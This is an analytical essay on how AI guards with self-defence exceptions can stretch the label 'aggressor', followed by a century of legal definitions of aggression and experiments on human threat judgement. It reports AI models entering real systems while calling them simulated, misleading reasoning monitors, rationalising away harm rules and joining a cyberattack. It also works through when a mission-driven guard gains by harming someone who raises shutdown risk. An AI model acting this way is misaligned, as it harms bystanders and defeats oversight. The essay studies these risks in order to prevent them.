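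Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how such a search gets around a ban. When programmers penalize the action an AI rates highest, its next choice may be the most similar action that avoids the penalty. If they forbid an AI to make people happy with heroin, it will very likely find some other drug or trick that works almost as well. A designer can check that no other square in noughts and crosses works like the centre, but nobody can list everything that works like heroin. A reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gave the real example of Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat, which found similar strategies in a naval wargame when rule changes blocked its earlier ones.

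A defence exception makes the search easier because the guard can keep action X and look for a description of the person that permits X, instead of finding a new action X′.

### Three causes of a wrong label

A guard that uses force against someone who isn't an aggressor may simply have made a mistake. For example, it might see a bailiff carry a television out of a house and, without access to court records, take him for a burglar. The guard will also mistakenly let some burglars past. Better records will reduce both kinds of error.

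The guard may instead have selected among descriptions. Imagine twenty ways of describing a bystander, each of which wrongly labels him a threat 5 per cent of the time. If the designer fixes one of them in advance, the guard mislabels one bystander in twenty. If the guard may act on any description that fits, only one of the twenty has to go wrong. When the errors are independent, the chance of that is

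1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or about 64 per cent, although no single description has become less accurate. To bring the total back to 5 per cent, each description could be wrong only 0.26 per cent of the time. Descriptions that rely on the same evidence tend to fail together, which lowers the figure. If all twenty always failed together, it would be 5 per cent.

Selection is hard to tell from honest error in a single case. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it changed its explanation to biased reasoning. Fresh copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, looked at each piece of evidence separately and judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly said so about 1 per cent of the time.

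Some of that gap could reflect an honest mistake, since the instructions had told the model it had no internet access. But when researchers added stronger signs that a target was real, the model acknowledged the possibility far more often and still continued at about the same rate. Describing the target as "simulated" made an attack acceptable, as describing it as an "aggressor" would for a guard. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

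Training can encourage this kind of reasoning. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained copies of a small OpenAI model to follow written rules, then rewarded them for breaking the rule against helping people cause harm. In 92 per cent of the harmful answers that followed, the models' reasoning argued that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same rewards. The trained models retained the rule but interpreted it so narrowly that the request fell outside it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found similar plausible justifications when a model's reward training conflicted with principles in its instructions. Both experiments deliberately rewarded the bad behaviour, so they show that such rewards can produce this reasoning, but not how often ordinary training does.

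Third, the label could follow correctly from a bad objective. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a machine that raises the probability of whatever future its user specifies. It has an emergency button for users who regret a wish, and any future in which someone presses the button gets a huge negative score. When a user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him. The user was about to cause an outcome with a terrible score, so the machine made no mistake about him.

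A guard whose objective is to complete a mission could come to treat the journalist in the same way. Write V for the value of the mission, Δp for the amount by which someone raises the chance of shutdown, and c for the cost of a response that removes the risk. The guard gains by responding whenever

Δp × V > c.

If the mission is worth 1,000,000 units and the journalist's report raises the chance of shutdown by 0.001 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 units. A response that uses up 5 units is therefore worthwhile. With these numbers, the guard has a reason to act against anyone who raises the chance of shutdown by more than one in 200,000.

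The calculation leaves out the risk of getting caught. If harming the journalist raised the chance of shutdown by one percentage point, the guard would expect to lose 10,000 and would do better to leave the journalist alone. But that reason disappears if the guard can act in secret. A designer could also add a penalty for harming people. A penalty above 5 would be enough here, but it would have to exceed 95 if the mission were worth ten times as much. Better evidence would not help, because the guard already has its facts right.

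### Five settings that can move

The baseline is the easiest setting to change, as the case of the rival firm's entry showed. A guard could even use its own plans as the baseline. If it forecast that the company would make a profit of 150 after building a new warehouse, a planning officer who refused the permit would count as harming the company, even though the company is no poorer than before.

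What the guard protects can expand through steps that each look reasonable. It protects a woman from attack. To do that it needs electricity and a network connection, so it protects those too. It also needs to stay switched on, so it protects its own operation, and by this reasoning the journalist endangers the woman's life. Every causal claim in this chain may be true, but the designer wrote the exception for attacks on her, and the journalist has not attacked her. The last step is a practical concern because researchers already test how AI agents behave when they face replacement, and one coding agent has publicly attacked a reviewer of its code.

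A longer time window makes small risks much larger. A neighbour with a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking in any given year has about a 4.9 per cent chance of doing so within fifty years. Laws of self-defence commonly require an imminent attack, which would exclude this neighbour. The time horizon also affects motives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that efforts to gain power need time to produce benefits. A guard concerned only with tonight would gain little by disarming the whole street.

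A guard may also have a probability threshold that nobody chose. In the journalist's case, the threshold was c/V, where c is what the guard gives up by responding and V is the value of the mission. The threshold falls when V rises or c falls. If the guard finds a way to stop people that cuts c to a hundredth, it has a reason to act against people who are a hundred times less likely to be dangerous.

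The last setting is the unit of agency, which determines whether the guard judges people one at a time or as a group. Suppose a hundred people join a protest outside the company's office, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking it. The chance that at least one attacks is about 9.5 per cent. If the guard treats the protest as a single agent, it may class the whole group as a threat and use force against any member, though no individual has become more likely to attack. It could likewise count a bystander who lends the journalist a phone as part of a hostile group. The guard cannot ignore groups altogether, because some people, such as a burglar and his lookout, do act together.

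Three possible values for each of the five settings give the guard 3⁵ = 243 descriptions of the same person. These descriptions overlap too much for the 64 per cent calculation to apply directly, but a guard free to choose among them has a good chance of finding one that fits.

### A night watchman for the world

Sometimes the people who write the mandate choose the wide settings themselves. In July 2025, alignment researcher Eric Neyman proposed a mandate of this kind in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, for the dangerous period when countries first build artificial superintelligence (ASI). He reached the idea independently of Dalrymple. A leading power or a coalition, perhaps under a treaty between the United States and China, would build an ASI to keep the peace between states. The proposal assumes that people have largely learned how to build AI systems they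 can trust.

The watchman's central task is fairly clear. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also prevent large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary crime to national governments. The mandate extends much further, though. The watchman would block or audit training runs that might produce a rival ASI, and resist attempts to shut it down or modify its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance. It would also stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, and prevent extortion and other underhand bargaining.

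Most of these duties have a good reason. For example, a watchman that any invader could switch off would protect nobody. But they also adopt several of the wide settings. The mandate protects the watchman's own operation, extends to the settlement of the galaxy and treats a training run as dangerous because of what it might produce. Suppose the journalist's report persuades many people that the watchman should go. Governments may retire it through the agreed procedure, but saboteurs may not unplug it. A mass campaign to replace the procedure itself falls between these cases, and somebody has to decide whether it is an attempt to shut the watchman down.

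Neyman suggests several safeguards. The major powers would agree on a written specification, including explicit compromises on disputes they can foresee, such as Taiwan. They could also verify that the system had been trained on that specification and had no back door. A panel of people, AIs, or people assisted by AIs would resolve ambiguities. The powers could, by consensus, amend the watchman's duties or retire it. Three systems might also divide its work, with one deciding what to do, a second checking that the action falls within the mandate, and a third carrying it out.

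Dividing the work directly addresses the problem of a system choosing among descriptions, because the system that proposes force no longer decides whether the mandate allows it. Neyman also suggests that the watchman could simulate a panel of people and follow the agreement they would reach. This addresses the problem less well, because the watchman would have some influence over the simulation.

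One reader objected that "preventing the initiation of violence" is very hard to define rigorously. The reader asked whether trespassing or squatting counts, and what the watchman should do if China sends police officers to Taiwan to make arrests. Rothbard's definition of aggression raised the same difficulty.

Other readers questioned the rest of the mandate. One wrote that most bargaining is underhand in some sense because it uses leverage over the other side. Another asked what countries would fall back on if negotiations failed and war were no longer possible. Existing property rights could serve as the fallback on Earth, but hardly in space. One reader thought that giving the watchman a global monopoly on force seemed alarmingly close to authoritarianism. Another expected any trained system to have values besides keeping the peace, so no country could trust it to be neutral.

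Neyman compares the specification to the U.S. Constitution, whose drafters compromised on hard questions because every state stood to gain from a union. The comparison is a reason to think the powers could agree on a text, but it is less helpful for disputes that nobody foresees, which would go to the panel. The invasion of Poland is a clear case of aggression despite the objections about definitions, so those objections count mainly against the duties that go beyond preventing war and mass killing.

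### Taking the choice away from the guard

For a defence exception, a designer could have a separate classifier, which the guard cannot alter, decide from the evidence whether someone is an aggressor. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person. Because it does so openly, he argued, developers could soon use such judgements as a value function for another system. If the guard can query the classifier only once per case, the error rate stays at 5 per cent instead of rising to 64.

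This works only while the guard cannot search for inputs that fool the classifier. In 2022 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a program stronger than the one that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The Center for Human-Compatible AI explains in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* that researchers trained an adversary program to find KataGo's weaknesses and learned that KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a loop. Such positions rarely occur in games between people, but an opponent can create them reliably. A guard might similarly provoke someone into shoving before it submits the case.

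A guard's explanations can also mislead a classifier. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the ones that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the incident because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably. The classifier should therefore collect its own evidence and ignore the guard's account. It will still use whatever baseline and time window its builders gave it.

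Human rulings are better suited to cases unlike anything in the training data. They would work for the two farmers, who can wait for an answer, but would be too slow for a stabbing. The guard also has to recognise that a case is doubtful. If it is certain that the journalist is dangerous, it will never ask for a ruling. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could infer most other restrictions from enough human corrections, without simply learning to manipulate the human. Manipulation remains a risk if the guard chooses which facts the judges see.

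A ruling may also lose its effect over time. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of trials when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three more steps had passed. Rulings will work best if the guard cannot do anything irreversible without one, and if something other than the guard's memory enforces them.

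Restricting an AI to a narrow list of acts limits the damage it can do without settling what a threat is. *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends confining an AI to kinds of action that people have approved, instead of allowing everything that isn't banned. A guard might be allowed to lock a door, sound an alarm, call the police or disable a gun that someone is firing. If it wrongly classed the journalist as a threat, it could do little more than lock a door and call the police, whichever of the three causes led to the mistake. But it would also miss attacks that the list doesn't cover, such as a poisoning. The listed acts can be dangerous too, since locking a door in a burning building could kill someone.

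Carlsmith expects an optimizer to put pressure on the borders of any forbidden category, especially if it has many routes to the same result. He is more hopeful about systems with few dangerous options. He also thinks that rules about a system's own actions tolerate more error than goals about the world's long-term future. Such a rule only has to lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the system actually meets, even if it doesn't match human judgement in every imaginable case.

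### Knowing the concept and being guided by it

The remaining proposal is to build a guard that does not push against its limits because it not only knows the human concept of an aggressor but cares about it. A guard can know the concept without caring about it, just as a forger knows what a genuine signature looks like and uses that knowledge to produce false ones. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that AI agents had joined a cyberattack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about the values it can describe.

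Carlsmith accepts the distinction but thinks present training methods narrow the gap. Models learn concepts such as honesty from human writing very early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* argues that developers could direct a system's goals at its own understanding of what people want, provided they did so before it became capable enough to escape their control. The essay describes this as feasible because deep networks have not shown sudden, unpredictable leaps at levels below human ability.

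How the system uses the concept also matters. A guard that tries to minimize the number of aggressors may still have a reason to lock up the neighbour who might attack within fifty years. Carlsmith recommends motives that apply to the action itself. A guard with such motives would check whether a person is an aggressor before using force, and refrain if not. Searching through 243 descriptions for a convenient one would not help it decide. It could still make errors, but it would have no reason to prefer errors that served its mission.

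Developers don't yet know how to make such a motive last. Carlsmith concedes that a system pursuing a long-term result will come into conflict with rules that limit how it may do so. Khursheed and colleagues gave some models a reason for the rules, but those models later argued away the rule against harm about as often as models that had learned only the rules. The reason given to the models was that following the rules served American interests. That is a strange basis for a rule against harm, so a better reason might have had more effect.

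## A century of drafting a definition of aggression

Since the First World War, governments have been trying to write an exception that lets states use force in self-defence. International law forbids states to attack one another but lets a victim fight back, so somebody has to decide which side attacked. The drafters represented communist governments, monarchies, colonial powers and former colonies. They shared few values, and some hoped that a definition based on observable acts would make their differences unimportant.

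### Signs that come too early or too late

In 1920 the League of Nations bound its members to protect one another against "external aggression" but did not define the term. Three years later a committee under the British politician Lord Robert Cecil looked for a definition. Its report, the Temporary Mixed Commission's *Commentary on the Definition of a Case of Aggression*, begins with two traditional tests of aggression, mobilising an army and crossing a frontier. The League's military advisers thought both had lost their value. Mobilisation now began in factories and warehouses, long before anyone called up soldiers. Crossing a frontier could be defensive, because a small state might have to seize a good position on its neighbour's soil before the neighbour massed its larger army. Two navies could also start a war on the high seas without crossing a frontier.

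The advisers also listed seven signs of aggressive intent in the order in which they would appear, from paper plans for industrial mobilisation to open hostilities. Most of the early signs could be innocent. For example, a government might stockpile raw materials because prices were low. The first sign that definitely showed intent was setting up war industries, but a government could hide this for a long time. The last two signs, military mobilisation and fighting, came too late to serve as a warning.

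The committee concluded that no simple definition was possible and that the League's Council should have complete discretion, guided by a list of factors. One factor was "a definitely aggressive policy", which uses the word it is meant to explain. The committee thought the aggressor would be clear in some cases, such as a surprise attack with poison gas, but difficult to identify when war followed a long period of tension in which both sides had mobilised.

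The committee also suggested that the Council could get better evidence by asking both armies to withdraw behind a line and counting a refusal against the side that made it. Ramsay MacDonald, who led the Labour opposition in Britain, later favoured a similar test, under which the aggressor is the party that refuses arbitration or ignores the award. Anyone can observe a refusal, but this test leaves the arbitrators to make the value judgement about who is entitled to what.

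### Chamberlain's warning

Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, rejected MacDonald's proposal on 24 November 1927, predicting that a definition would be "a trap for the innocent and a sign-post for the guilty" (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 1927). He argued that a rule written for circumstances nobody can foresee might name the victim as the aggressor, and that an aggressor who knew the test would take care to pass it. He also cited the Italian jurist Vittorio Scialoja, who thought that an aggressor with a little diplomatic skill would get the other side to attack first.

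Scialoja's aggressor optimizes against a fixed rule, like the guard that provokes someone into shoving before it submits the case. Chamberlain still hoped that the League would have little difficulty naming an aggressor once it knew the circumstances. Hansard (1927) also records that, eight days earlier, the MP Joseph Kenworthy had asked what use the word "aggression" was in a resolution if nobody could define it. Chamberlain replied that it was wiser to let the competent authority decide "when the facts are before them". So he thought that people could apply the word without a definition.

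### Five acts and no excuses

The Soviet Union took the opposite view. In July 1933 its foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, signed three treaties in London that together covered eleven states, and Finland joined the following January. Under the *Convention for the Definition of Aggression* (1933), the aggressor is the state that is first to do any of the following:

1. declare war on another state;
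2. invade another state's territory with its armed forces;
3. attack another state's territory, ships or aircraft;
4. blockade another state's coasts or ports;
5. support armed bands that have invaded another state from its own territory, or refuse to do what it can to cut off their help.

No political, military, economic or other consideration can excuse any of these acts. An annex rules out particular excuses, including a revolution in the other country, defects in its administration, unpaid debts and economic boycotts. A state whose trade has collapsed because of a boycott therefore may not respond by sending troops. The same rule would forbid the guard to use force against the price-cutting rival that is taking the firm's customers.

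This definition comes closest of any in this history to what a programmer would want, because an observer with a clock and an agreed map could apply nearly all of it. The drafters made their value judgements when they chose the list, so that nobody would have to make them again. For instance, they included blockades and left out economic ruin. The map also depends on judgements, because a state can invade only territory that belongs to another. Aggression between individuals depends on property rights in the same way.

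*Question of defining aggression* (1952), a later report by the UN Secretary-General, collects the arguments over the list. Di Soragna, an Italian delegate, objected that the list could trigger international action over one burnt cottage, while a state that massacred another's nationals for several days might fall outside it. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain liked the automatic method because governments would avoid naming an aggressor if they could, and the method relieved them of that responsibility. Castañeda of Mexico accepted that any rule produces injustice in isolated cases, but he thought the purpose of law was to let everyone foresee the consequences of their acts, and that decisions made without a rule would be arbitrary.

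### The shots at Mainila

The list soon faced the kind of test Chamberlain had predicted. On 26 November 1939 the Soviet government announced that Finnish artillery had fired on the border village of Mainila and killed four Soviet soldiers. Finland denied it, said the shots had come from the Soviet side, and proposed a joint inquiry and a withdrawal by both armies. On 30 November the Soviet Union invaded, presenting this as a response to Finnish attacks, while Finland said it was defending itself against an invasion.

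Both governments had accepted the 1933 definition and had no need to dispute its meaning. If Finnish guns had fired first, Finland had attacked Soviet territory and was the aggressor, and nothing could excuse it. If they had not, the Soviet Union was the aggressor. Most historians now believe the Soviet side staged the shelling. The definition required no value judgement, but its result depended on a single fact that one party could fake.

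The League's Assembly condemned the Soviet Union anyway, and the League expelled it. The United Nations report cites this case and Italy's war against Ethiopia as evidence that the League could manage without a definition. But discretion also had a drawback, according to the report. In several other conflicts, the League avoided naming an aggressor because it hoped silence would make it easier to stop the fighting. The report singles out Japan's conflict with China as one that a rigid definition might have changed.

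### A notion that nobody can define

After the Second World War, Robert Jackson, the American chief prosecutor at Nuremberg, told the court that the 1933 convention was among the most authoritative sources on the definition of aggression. PHDN's *21 Nov. 45* (1945) reproduces his speech. The judges convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war without adopting the convention's definition or any other. They reviewed the events before and during the war and found that twelve of Germany's wars had been aggressive.

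Jean Spiropoulos, a Greek lawyer, turned this practice into a theory in 1951 for the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. He argued that governments rely on a "natural" notion of aggression, which has two objective parts, using some kind of violence and acting first, and one subjective part, aggressive intention. He held that this notion is "inherent to any human mind" and cannot be defined, so any legal definition would be artificial.

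The first claim resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but Spiropoulos himself weakened it by saying that the notion of aggression changes from one period to another, that it is rooted in the "feeling" of governments, and that its application ultimately depends on each government's opinion. This view is close to restricted particularism, which looks for the pattern in people's responses. Castañeda objected that the notion cannot guide relations between states if people do not all have the same intuitive idea of aggression.

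The International Law Commission tried a general formula instead of a list. According to its *Question of Defining Aggression*, the final version covered any threat or use of force by one state against another except in self-defence or on the decision or recommendation of a UN body. The members rejected it by seven votes to three, with one abstention. Some thought it left out conceivable kinds of aggression, and others thought it would restrict the UN's freedom to act.

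Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British lawyer, found a more basic fault in formulas of this type. They don't specify when a state is acting in self-defence, which is usually what the two sides disagree about. The formula would be circular for a guard, because the guard may use force only against an aggressor, an aggressor is someone who uses force other than in defence, and defence is force against an aggressor.

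### How the parts of Resolution 3314 fit together

The UN General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression by consensus in December 1974, as Resolution 3314, after four special committees and more than twenty years of negotiation. Benjamin Ferencz, a former Nuremberg prosecutor, reports in *A Proposed Definition of Aggression* that the delegates all readily agreed to include a general statement, a list of acts, a reminder of the Security Council's authority and an explanation of when force is lawful. They disagreed about what to put in each part.

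The United Nations' *Definition of aggression* begins by defining aggression as the use of armed force by one state against another's sovereignty, territory or independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN Charter. If soldiers from state X crossed into state Y and opened fire, the Security Council would apply the remaining articles roughly as follows.

1. **Who used force first?** Under Article 2, first use "in contravention of the Charter" is *prima facie* evidence of aggression, which means that it is enough unless something outweighs it. If X used force first, the presumption is against X. But the Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, so if X says that militias sent by Y attacked it last week, the Council has to decide whether this is true and whether it justifies the crossing.
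2. **Is the act on the list?** Article 3 names invasion, bombardment, blockade, attacks on another state's forces and the sending of armed bands, among other acts. X's crossing is on the list.
3. **Do other circumstances matter?** The Council may still decline to call the act aggression, for instance because it was not serious enough. If X's soldiers were a lost patrol that fired a few shots, the Council could stop here.
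4. **Is the list complete?** Under Article 4 it is not. The Council may add other acts, such as a cyberattack that shuts down Y's power stations.
5. **Is a people fighting for self-determination?** Article 7 preserves the right of peoples under colonial or racist regimes, or other alien domination, to "struggle" for independence and receive support. If X's soldiers were helping such a people, X would claim its protection.

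Article 7 does not specify whether "struggle" includes armed struggle or whether "support" includes weapons, and governments that had backed opposite sides in colonial wars read it in opposite ways. *Definition of Aggression*, a 2008 introduction to the resolution by the British international lawyer Elizabeth Wilmshurst, describes other compromises. Coastal states worried that protecting their fish stocks might count as an attack on a foreign fleet, so the delegates added a note to reassure them. They agreed on the clause about armed bands only after narrowing it from organising and supporting such bands to "sending" them.

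The resolution was meant to guide the Security Council, but Wilmshurst found that the Council had rarely if ever used it that way. The International Court of Justice has relied on it, and in 1986 held that its clause on armed bands reflects customary law.

### Character, gravity, scale and "manifest"

In 2010 the members of the International Criminal Court met in Kampala, Uganda, and added Article 8 bis to the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute. The court has been able to prosecute aggression since July 2018. The article repeats the list of acts from Resolution 3314 and adds two conditions. Only people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime, which excludes ordinary soldiers. The act must also be a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter "by its character, gravity and scale".

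Scale mainly concerns how large the operation is and how long it lasts, while gravity concerns how serious the harm is. Character is the hardest to define, and lawyers usually connect it with the kind of force a state used and its reasons for using it. The delegates agreed that no single component could be enough alone. A border patrol that kills one guard does not meet the requirement of scale, even if it clearly broke the law. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 was large and destructive, so a dispute about whether such a campaign was aggression would mostly concern its character. NATO said it was protecting the Albanians of Kosovo. At Kampala the American delegation proposed stating that force used to prevent genocide or similar crimes would not be aggression, but the other delegations did not accept this.

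The court's supporting rules describe "manifest" as an objective qualification, so a leader cannot escape liability by showing that he believed the war was legal. But the rules do not specify how obvious a violation has to be, or to whom. An AI designer who restricted a defence exception to flagrant cases would need a similar term, and the drafters at Kampala did not define theirs in measurable terms.

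| Provision | What an observer could check | What calls for a value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| London conventions, 1933 | Which state was first to commit a listed act | Little, once everyone accepts the borders |
| Resolution 3314, Article 2 | Who first used armed force | Whether the Charter allowed it; whether other circumstances outweigh it |
| Article 3 | Invasion, bombardment, blockade | Whether the acts of armed bands are grave enough to count |
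| Article 4 | Whether an act is missing from the list | Whether to add it |
| Article 7 | Who is fighting and who supports them | Whether the regime is alien domination; what support is legitimate |
| Article 8 bis | Who commands the army; how large the operation was | Character, gravity and whether the violation is manifest |

Some entries in the last column are questions of law, which a trained lawyer could answer without consulting her own values. But the law, like the farmers' land register, already contains somebody's decision about who is entitled to what.

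### Ukraine

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it claimed that it and two breakaway regions it had just recognised as states were acting in self-defence under the Charter. The Security Council has the discretion that Resolution 3314 describes, but Russia used its veto there. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, deplored Russia's "aggression" by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Most governments were therefore willing to apply the word to a flagrant case, whatever they thought of its definition.

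The International Criminal Court cannot try Russian leaders for aggression, because Russia is not a member and could veto a referral by the UN Security Council. Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, therefore agreed in 2025 to establish a special tribunal, whose definition of the crime closely follows Article 8 bis. The journalist Anderson (2026) reports in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its "skeleton phase"* that 36 states and the European Union created the tribunal in May 2026.

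The tribunal has not started work, so no judge has yet had to decide what "manifest" means in this case. On 25 November 2026 Ukraine's parliament voted to join the committee that will manage the tribunal, making Ukraine the tenth state to complete its domestic procedures. At least sixteen must ratify before the tribunal can begin, according to h.ua's *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law three days later, according to BlackSeaNews' *Зеленський підписав закон про приєднання України до Керівного комітету Спецтрибуналу*.

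### Bargaining or the concept?

Drafters have their own interests in how aggression is defined. When Chamberlain warned against definitions, he was also opposing a scheme under which naming an aggressor would automatically lead to sanctions, and he told the House of Commons that other countries wanted Britain in the scheme for its navy. Britain later changed its position. In a Nuremberg transcript on the PHDN site, the prosecution describes the fear that a definition would be a trap as a view the British government had held "for a time". The Soviet Union sponsored the strictest definition and violated it within seven years.

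Some of the vagueness is therefore weak evidence about whether aggression can be defined. The notes about fishing, and probably the ambiguous word "struggle", are there because delegates needed a text everyone could accept. A drafter who didn't need votes might have written a clearer text, but she would have had to take a side on colonial wars to do it.

Bargaining is a less convincing explanation for the difficulties over self-defence, gravity and the purpose of using force. These difficulties recurred from 1923 to 2010 among governments with different interests. Philosophers, who had no treaty to negotiate, ran into similar problems when they tried to identify who is liable to defensive force. This similarity is the best evidence in the record that part of the difficulty comes from the concept itself, although lawyers and philosophers have read each other for centuries, so the evidence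 from the two fields is not independent.

Governments' interests may also explain some of what the drafters agreed on, since every government benefits from a rule that protects borders and only governments had a vote. A stateless people living under occupation might have listed occupation first. The 1933 list is also precise largely because states have mostly agreed on where their borders are, whereas a guard that protects a person's reputation or livelihood has no similarly agreed boundaries to rely on.

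## Experiments on how people judge threats and attackers

Spiropoulos thought that every human mind contains a notion of aggression. If he was right, a machine could learn this notion from people's judgments, without anyone writing a definition. This would only work if those judgments were stable, and psychologists have tested whether they are by changing details that seem irrelevant to whether someone is a threat.

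Two people may disagree about whether a stranger is a threat because they rank strangers differently, with one fearing the loud man most and the other the silent one. They may also rank everyone alike but have different thresholds for how high someone must rank to be called a "threat". The ranking, rather than the threshold, reflects the content of their concept. A machine guard could copy a shared ranking even if people's thresholds varied. Its designer could then set the threshold, but would have to decide how many harmless people the guard may stop for each attacker it catches.

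### When threats become rare

In 1960 Webster's dictionary defined "aggression" as "an unprovoked attack or invasion". Levari, Gilbert and colleagues write in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018) that the concept can now include asking people where they are from. They wanted to know whether a concept expands when clear examples of it become scarce.

In one experiment, 48 Harvard students each saw 800 computer-generated faces for half a second apiece and said whether each person was a threat. The faces came from a series of 60, which the researchers made by blending faces that other people had rated least threatening into those rated most threatening. For one group, half the faces came from the threatening end of the series throughout. For the other, that share fell from 50 per cent in the first 200 trials to 6 per cent from trial 351 onwards. The first group judged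 the same faces the same way at the beginning and the end. The second group began to call faces threatening that they had earlier judged harmless.

Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Some were harmless, such as asking volunteers to list cities they would like to visit. Others were ambiguous, such as giving people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching. The rest were clearly unethical. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

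Levari and colleagues report the size of these shifts as regression coefficients, 4.84 for the faces (95 per cent confidence interval 3.12 to 6.53) and 5.10 for the proposals (3.09 to 7.10). Both are clearly above zero. Each coefficient measures, in log odds, how much the change in the steepness of the response curve over the trials differed between the two groups, so it doesn't convert directly into a number of extra faces or proposals. The plotted curves show more plainly that people applied the label to milder cases.

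The researchers tested warnings and prizes only with coloured dots, which ran from purple to blue. Students called more purple dots blue as blue ones became rare, even when the researchers had told them that this would happen. In a further version with 91 students, some also heard that the five most consistent participants would each win $10. The prize made the shift smaller but did not remove it, and asking people to be consistent did not reduce it. Whether a warning or a prize would steady judgements about threatening faces is still unknown.

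Despite the paper's title, these experiments are mainly evidence about where people set a threshold. The researchers had placed every face on a single scale beforehand, so they could detect a change in the students' threshold but not a change in what the students thought makes a face threatening. A 2025 conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, suggests that more than the threshold can change. In one task, people rated how similar colours were without sorting them into categories, and their ratings also depended on which colours were common. Nobody has yet shown the same for threats.

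### Why the line moves

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe an influential explanation called range-frequency theory. People judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by how many recent items it exceeds. In a simple version,

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F,

where J is how threatening a face seems, R is its position in the range, F is the share of recent faces that are less threatening, and w is the weight on the range. Take face 30 of the 60. R is always about 0.49. While half the faces come from the threatening end, F is about 0.48, but it rises to 0.91 when only 6 per cent do. If w is one half, J rises from 0.49 to 0.70. Someone who says "threat" whenever J exceeds 0.6 will start calling this person a threat, although the face hasn't changed.

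If this account is right, extending the range should cancel the shift, because R would fall as F rose. Levari reported in 2022 that extending the range of the rare category reduced or eliminated the shift.

Robert Wilson proposed a different model, in which each answer depends on earlier items and answers. In this model, people contrast each item with earlier ones, which produces the shift, but they also tend to repeat their previous answers, which counteracts it. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (2020), Devine, Neumann and colleagues repeated the dot and research-proposal tasks with 60 younger and 60 older adults. The older adults shifted less, and in Wilson's model, part of the difference comes from their repeating answers more often.

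Under either explanation, people in a quiet town and a violent one could rank strangers identically and still give a machine different labels.

### Feedback can reverse the shift

Airport screeners and radiologists tend to make the opposite mistake, missing more weapons or tumours when these are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the difference can depend on whether people are told if they were right. They analysed the answers of 51 people who judged whether dots were blue. As the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 per cent, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue if they got no feedback, and fewer if they got feedback after every answer. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave a similar result, except that people who had the feedback first stayed cautious after it stopped.

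Lyu and colleagues think people monitor different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, people who keep answering "not blue" may suspect that they are giving that answer too often and correct for it. With feedback, they learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more reluctant to say "blue".

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate this kind of caution from ability. Write H for the share of real targets that someone reports, F for the share of non-targets they wrongly report, and z for the function that converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Then

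sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Three invented guards illustrate the difference.

| Guard | Attackers reported | Harmless people reported | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Cautious about accusing | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Less able to tell them apart | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

The first two guards distinguish attackers from harmless people equally well and differ only in their threshold. The third catches as many attackers as the second but is worse at telling them apart from harmless people.

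*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target among distractors. When targets became rare, the criterion rose by 1.80 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The rise was about 0.97 larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests publication bias, so 1.80 is probably an overestimate. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Still, the direction of the shift is consistent, and it is the opposite of what happened with the faces.

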